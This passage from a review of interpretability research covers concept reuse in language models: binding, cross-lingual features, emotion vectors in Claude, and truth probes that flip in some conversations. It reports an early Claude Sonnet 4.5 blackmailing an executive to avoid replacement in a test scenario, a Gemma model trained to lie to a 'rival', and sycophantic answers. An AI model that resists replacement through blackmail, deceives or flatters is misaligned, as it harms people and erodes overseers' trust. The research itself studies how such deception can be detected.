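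When these models succeed, they seem to use location to track which features belong to the same object. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave an earlier version, Qwen2-VL, an image and a caption that left out one of the objects, then studied how the model described the missing object. In the model's middle layers, the activations mainly reflected where the missing object was, whatever it looked like. A few layers later, they reflected its colour and shape. The model apparently works out the object's position first, then uses it to look up the features there.

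Assouel and colleagues tested this by changing the position labels. In a transformer's *attention* mechanism, each image patch has a vector called a *key*, which determines whether later computation retrieves information from that patch. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two locations, then added it to the keys of one object's patches and subtracted it from those of the other. This in effect swapped the objects' position labels while leaving their colours and shapes unchanged. When asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other in 93% to 99% of cases. The same change had far less effect in earlier layers, so the model relies on these labels at a particular stage.

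Assouel and colleagues also traced the model's binding errors to failures of this mechanism, and improved its answers by correcting the mechanism's outputs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this to natural photographs, where amplifying the model's representations of spatial order corrected binding failures. The study found that these representations come mainly from the part of the model that processes the image, and to a lesser extent from the part that processes language.

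Language models also track which attributes belong to which things when they process text. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that the models add the same label vector to a thing and its attribute, and that changing these labels makes the models attach attributes to the wrong things in predictable ways. A label doesn't depend on what it is attached to, so it works like a variable in a rule-based system. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that these networks merely implement such a system, but the networks learned to do so through gradient descent, without a designer specifying the labels, and are less reliable than a system of explicit rules would be.

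### From one language to another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with separate features that tracked the language of the answer. A model could do well in both English and French without sharing features, because sentences with the same meaning have few words in common and each language could be learned separately.

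When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made the model give a synonym in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it answer with the word for "cold". Changing only the language features changed the language of the answer. The concepts and the language therefore behaved as separate parts that could be recombined. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

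Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in two open models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Their study, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, found that some of these features are shared across languages. Removing only the shared features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to near chance in many languages, which shows that the features carry the grammatical information. Changing the features during translation altered the chosen property in the output, which shows that the models use this information.

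A model may represent a concept such as "red" in the same way in two languages and still fail to carry a new association with it from one language to the other. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) shows models a scene with coloured objects and a text that assigns an item to each colour, then asks in a different language about one of the items. The image and the correct answer stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the languages. The models were fragile on this task. To locate the association, the study swaps the internal states of two objects at one layer and measures how far the score of the correct item drops.

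### From one format to another

A task can also have a reusable representation. Given several examples such as "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", a language model will answer "Peru" with "Lima". Researchers showed in 2023 that if they took a vector from the end of such a prompt and inserted it while the model processed a new word without any examples, the model would often perform the same task.

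Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) tested whether task representations transfer from text to images in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. They took the vector from a prompt with written examples and inserted it while the model processed an image, and the model then often performed the task on what the image showed. The image doesn't indicate which task to perform, so the inserted vector must supply that information. Vectors from written instructions alone also worked. The same task therefore has a similar representation whether the model infers it from examples or reads a description of it.

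Training on images can change how a model handles text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) uses written problems with up to eight objects to compare models trained only on text with models also trained on images. A model can find the answer *positionally*, by remembering that it belongs to the third item, for example, or *symbolically*, by matching the content of the question. To tell these strategies apart, the study swapped internal states between pairs of problems for which the two strategies would give different answers. The text-only models mostly used position, while the models also trained on images mostly matched content.

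This transfer differs from reusing a fixed vector because the model carried over a way of linking concepts and applied it to concepts it already had. An item's position in a list is a convenient shortcut in text, and learning from images seems to have made that shortcut less useful.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) examines in detail how Claude Sonnet 4.5 reuses concepts such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. From the result, they removed the directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

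The resulting vectors also responded to situations very different from those in the original stories. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the activity of the "terrified" vector in later layers but made no clear difference in early ones. The vector thus responded to the danger of the situation, although the user had expressed only pleasure.

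To test whether the model uses these vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues first had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then added each vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, enough to turn an even choice into a preference of about 77%, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlations from the first experiment were good predictors of how adding each vector changed the scores.

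The same vectors affected more complicated behaviour. In one fictional scenario, the model is given information that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, while steering the other way reduced it to 0%. The blackmail rate alone is an incomplete measure, because strong steering away from "calm" often made the model reveal the affair to the entire company, which did not count as blackmail. But vectors extracted from stories about other characters changed what the model did in its own role, which is strong evidence of reuse.

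*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* objects that emotions in animals also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and that the experiments do not show this in Claude. This is an objection to calling the states emotions, which is a separate question from whether the model has a reusable concept of desperation. The steering experiments bear directly on the second question. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not imply subjective experience.

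The study also found a form of binding. The model represented the speaker's emotions with nearly the same vectors whether the speaker was the user or Claude, and these vectors stayed similar when the researchers replaced the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2". It represented the other party's emotions with a second set of vectors, nearly perpendicular to the first but with almost the same pattern of similarities among the emotions. This resembles the separate groups for agents and patients that Hinton and colleagues suggested, except that the roles here are "speaker" and "other", and the model learned them from text.

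The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion from the earlier text when it becomes relevant, much as Qwen2-VL looks up an object's colour from its position. Neither set of vectors keeps a permanent record of how a particular person feels. When a text described one person as calm and another as angry, and later referred to the calm one as "her", the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers while the "angry" vector stayed low. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would track a character's emotion continuously, but the one they trained rarely responded to anything recognisably emotional in ordinary documents.

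## How context changes a concept's representation

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from short stories, but they also activated in a sensible way on a question about a drug dose. A direction that separates true answers from false ones transfers less well. In some conversations, it starts to mark true answers as false and false answers as true.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found this with yes/no questions. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded its activations as it processed that word. They then fitted a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with no conversation before them. Because the researchers supplied the answers,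 they could also see how the model represented answers it would never give.

To summarise the probe's results on a set of questions, they used a margin score:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5, so a negative margin means the probe scores non-factual answers higher overall.

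A simple game made the margin negative, meaning that non-factual answers scored higher than factual ones on new questions. In the game, the user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two example questions with reversed answers follow. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped. The factuality probe may have learned to detect the answer that fits the context, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day versions of the questions included, still labelled according to the facts. They used this more robust direction in the rest of their experiments.

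### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two written conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as the share of factual answers shows:

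| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case because the consciousness questions have debatable answers. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness gave results similar to the replayed one. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

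The readings can also change back quickly. The factuality readings flipped back and forth as Gemma processed a scripted argument between two language models, in which one says that they are conscious and the other denies it. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the topic's margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

Text framed as fiction had much less effect. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply was a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings barely changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed them more, but still far less than the conversations did.

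### What the direction might measure

The direction may have changed meaning during the conversation, so that a high score no longer indicates a true answer. Or it may always have represented what is true for the character the model is playing, and the answers' scores changed because the character did.

To compare these explanations, suppose that the probe's score is a weighted sum of three properties of an answer. The weight a applies to whether the answer is true, b to whether the situation calls for it, and c to whether the current character holds it to be true. Each property is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The factual answer to a question then gets these scores:

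| Setting | True | Called for | Held by the character | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | +1 | +1 | +1 | a + b + c |
| Opposite day | +1 | −1 | +1 | a − b + c |
| Chakras conversation, general fact | +1 | +1 | +1 | a + b + c |
| Chakras conversation, question about chakras | +1 | −1 | −1 | a − b − c |

The refitted probe was trained only on the settings in the top two rows. If it gives the factual answer the same score in both, b must be 0, but any split of the remaining weight between a and c fits equally well. In the chakras conversation, general facts still score a + c, while the factual answer about chakras scores a − c, which is negative if c is larger than a. A direction with a constant meaning can therefore produce the whole pattern.

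A complete change of meaning would have reversed the general facts too, which did not happen. For that explanation to hold, the code for truth would have to reverse for one topic and stay the same for the rest. The scripted argument also supports the role-play explanation, because the facts stay the same and only the speaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards it too, and warn against assuming that a "factuality" direction keeps that meaning in every context.

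*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides further support from tests on Llama-3.3-70B. Truth probes fitted on facts about the world also worked on statements about fictional worlds, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. This is consistent with a direction that represents what is true in the relevant setting, but the probes could also be detecting ordinary truth, since a correct sentence about a novel is true in that sense too.

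Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the role explanation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted the same Llama model to play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods the figure would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light, with statements also false today that the figure would have rejected. The model identified itself as the character in every test. But on the truth probe, the accepted falsehoods rose only slightly relative to the rejected ones and still scored among the false statements.

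Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's replies. This probably doesn't explain why their results differ, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with statements in the model's replies. But in the chakras conversation, the model had apparently already made the strange claims itself, while a prompt that names Darwin contains no earlier claims. The direction may therefore mark agreement with what the current speaker has said so far, rather than with everything the character would accept.

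A character with a mixture of true and false views on one topic would help to separate these explanations. The chakras conversation can't do this, because by its end the model gave no factual answers about chakras at all, so truth and the character's answers were exact opposites. With mixed views, the explanations make different predictions:

- If the code for truth has reversed for the topic, the character's true views should flip along with its false ones.
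- If the direction marks the character's views, it should rank all of them above the statements the character rejects, including views that nobody has mentioned.
- If it marks agreement with earlier remarks, it should work for those remarks and their close consequences, but not for unmentioned views.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

A model can still represent the truth when a probe's reading is reversed. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are identical on ally trials, so fitting a probe for one is the same as fitting a probe for the other, but they are opposites on rival trials.

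Jayabahu measures a probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random example with the bit set to 1 scores higher than a random example with the bit set to 0. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed. If a probe fitted on ally trials has an AUROC of x for the truth on rival trials, its AUROC for the required answer must be 1 − x.

One version of Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to lie on every rival trial. At its last layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true bit. Because the second probe had about twice as many examples, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

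This probe cannot be recovering the true bit by combining the required answer with whether the speaker is an ally or a rival, because that is a parity problem, which no weighted sum can solve. The activations must therefore contain the bit in some other form, possibly as a copy of the number in the prompt. To test for copying, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with a comparison, such as whether one queue was longer than another. In a Gemma model that followed instructions to lie, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

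The opposite-day refit uses the same remedy by making the truth and the required answer disagree in the fitting data. Removing the remaining ambiguity would also require fitting the probe on examples in which the truth and the character's views disagree.

### Directions that turn between layers

A similar reversal can happen within a single pass through the network. Yang and colleagues measured the truth direction across layers, separately under honest and lying prompts. Once true and false statements had separated in the early layers, the two directions were nearly parallel. They became perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite in later ones.

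The same turn occurred when a model agreed with a user's wrong opinion and when it had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint. In the viewpoint task, the direction separating left from right turned, so the effect is not specific to truth. When the model gave wrong answers because it lacked the relevant knowledge, the effect did not appear in the same form.

Such a turn doesn't require any component of the representation to rotate. Suppose that the difference between true and false statements has a fixed part of length 1 for truth and a perpendicular part of length k for the answer the model is about to give. The difference is then (1, k) under the honest prompt and (1, −k) under the lying prompt, and their cosine similarity is

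(1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

This is 1 when k is 0, 0 when k is 1, and −0.8 when k is 3. As the planned answer makes up more of the activations in later layers, the combined directions turn away from each other, even though the truth part stays fixed. Jayabahu's results are consistent with this account, because in the cases with reversed readings, probes fitted on ally trials still read the true bit correctly in earlier layers.

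Yang and colleagues also looked for the components responsible for the change. Under the honest prompt, they replaced the outputs of a handful of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, with those heads' average outputs under lying prompts. This shifted the answers towards lies and turned the direction, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the turn and the lie have a common cause, not that one produces the other.

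The conversations about chakras and consciousness may work differently. Lampinen and colleagues found that readings of the topic's answers were reversed from the point where factuality first became decodable, about a third of the way through the network.

Ordinary supporting text also changes truth directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared each statement's truth vector with and without added context in four models. The two vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle layers. A probe fitted on statements without context therefore probably has a better chance of working on statements with context in the middle layers than in the early ones.

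### How ordinary contexts move words

The examples so far involve lies, games and role-play, but every sentence changes the representations of its words to some extent. Hu and colleagues therefore describe a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which its word appears. For each of 40 words, ranging from "belief" to "carpet", they sampled 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the clouds' shapes across language models. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 on corrected kernel alignment, a measure of similarity.

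To measure the effect of a particular context, they placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, which asked about a word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge. The displacement of word w in context τ is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the word's representation and τ₀ is the neutral prompt. If a context moved every word in the same way, one vector would describe its whole effect. Hu and colleagues found instead that the leading direction of variation among the displacements accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance.

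But this figure leaves out the average displacement, because variance measures differences from the average. Their measure of spread implies that a typical displacement was 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such large spaces would be nearly at right angles. So the words share a substantial common shift, as one might expect when they all enter the same new sentence, but no single direction describes the remaining differences.

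These differences are partly related to meaning. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 across four models and three depths. Concrete words such as "carpet" tended to move in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41, but concreteness had no consistent relationship with how far a word moved. Squaring the correlations shows that close neighbours in meaning account for at most 10% of the variation in the rankings, and concreteness for at most 17%. These patterns are modest but real, since even a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant with about 1,000 words.

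In a stronger test, Hu and colleagues used displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict those in three other models. If "justice" moves much like "freedom" in Qwen, and unlike "carpet", the method predicts that "justice" will also move much like "freedom" in Llama-3.1-8B. For each held-out word, they averaged the target model's displacements for the training words, giving more weight to words whose displacements in Qwen were more similar to the held-out word's. In all three target models, this predicted both the size of the displacement and its difference from the average direction better than shuffled weights, which gave results near zero.

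### Whether relations between concepts stay the same

Hu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain how concepts can be both stable and flexible. In Hinton and colleagues' 1986 account, a concept was a stable pattern of activity. Hu and colleagues instead place the stability in the relations between concepts, which they say remain consistent while the concepts' representations change.

Their evidence mainly supports a narrower claim. They compared different models in the same context and found similar relations, which doesn't establish whether the relations within one model stay the same across contexts. Those relations will usually change if a new context moves representations by different amounts or in different directions. For example, if two words start 5 units apart and only one of them moves, by 3 units, the new distance can be anything from 2 to 8. In the chakras conversation,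 an extreme case, answers that had been on the same side of the probe as general falsehoods moved to the same side as general truths.

A prompt can even give words an entirely new set of relations. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 everyday words at random on a 4 × 4 grid and showed Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk between neighbouring words. To measure how well the representations matched the grid, they used the *Dirichlet energy*:

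E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average representation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. It fell as the walk grew longer, and plotting a late layer's representations along the two directions of greatest variation showed the grid. The energy would be zero if every word had the same representation, but the representations remained distinct and the energy never reached zero.

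A model can keep a concept's old relations while learning new ones from context. When Park, Lee and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle still occupied the two largest dimensions of the model's representations, and the new ring appeared in the next two. Even so, with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order.

These pictures don't show that the model has worked out the shape of the grid. *Induction heads* are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next. According to *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Arditi argued that such heads explain the model's improving predictions without any representation of the whole grid, and Ransome replicated his findings. Other researchers found evidence that both copying and inference contribute. Local copying might also produce the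 pictures, because mixing part of the previous word's representation into each word's would make neighbours' representations more alike.

A representation of the grid should also be useful for tasks other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. After the walk, they gave each model examples of a rule that moved two steps across the grid, then asked it to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty with the rule cannot fully explain the low accuracy. The words' representations also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk.

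Lepori and colleagues call such a representation *inert* because a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it for the new task. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, succeeded only some of the time. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion on a version of the task that labels positions with names of fruit. The paper counts a representation only if that representation contributes causally to the model's predictions. Whether a relation learned from a prompt becomes a reusable concept may therefore depend on details of the task.

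Context can also move activations within a fixed geometric structure. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes Llama 3.2 models reading numbers sampled from a normal distribution. Activations for different means lay along one curved surface, and those for different spreads lay along another. When the distribution changed, the activations moved along and across these surfaces. Here the concept of a mean keeps the same geometry, and an activation's position on it shows the model's current estimate.

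### Using probes in new settings

It is hard to predict how well a fixed probe will work in a new setting. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model should join a group conversation, reports that a probe fitted on three-line contexts performed near chance on full conversations. *Don't Ask* (2026), by contrast, tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. From the second to the tenth turn of a conversation, the probes still separated high from low values in all 32 combinations of model and concept, though somewhat less sharply for interest and impulsivity.

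Ying and colleagues found a geometric quantity that predicts how well a truth probe will transfer. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, it is

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the data have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, but the weighted version is 0.83, because the probes disagree only about a dimension that hardly varies. Across pairs of data sets, the weighted version accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

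Their probes transferred well between kinds of fact, but scored only about 0.55 when the model gave a wrong answer to please a user. A probe fitted on all the data sets together worked on each of them. So when probes transfer poorly between two settings, the settings may still share a direction that neither alone has enough variety to identify.

Fitting a new probe for each setting can create the opposite problem, because the new probe's score on its own can wrongly suggest that a prompt has reversed the representation. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive the rival, and compared a fixed truth probe with probes refitted on the ally trials of each prompt. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

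Even together, the scores of a fixed probe and a refitted probe may not show what has changed in a model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model during further training on coding tasks. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe's score fell to 0.792. These scores don't show how much of the fixed probe's decline comes from a change of direction and how much from lost information.

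### Steering in new settings

The effect of a steering vector can also change with context, so a vector fitted in one context may push the model the wrong way in another. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction on the activations just before the model answers yes or no. With no preceding conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to say yes. After the conversation about chakras, it made the model more likely to say no to questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, it had similar effects with and without the conversation. This direction comes from an earlier word position than the factuality direction, so the reversal does not establish what the factuality direction represents.

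The direction that reads a concept most accurately may also steer the model poorly. Jayabahu's probe fitted on both allies and rivals read the true bit perfectly in the reward-trained Gemma model, but adding its direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. In a Gemma model that was following instructions to lie, the probe fitted only on ally trials read the bit less accurately but had more influence on the answers. Ying and colleagues likewise found that directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced performance. A direction that works as a probe in many settings therefore still needs a steering test in each setting where someone plans to use it.
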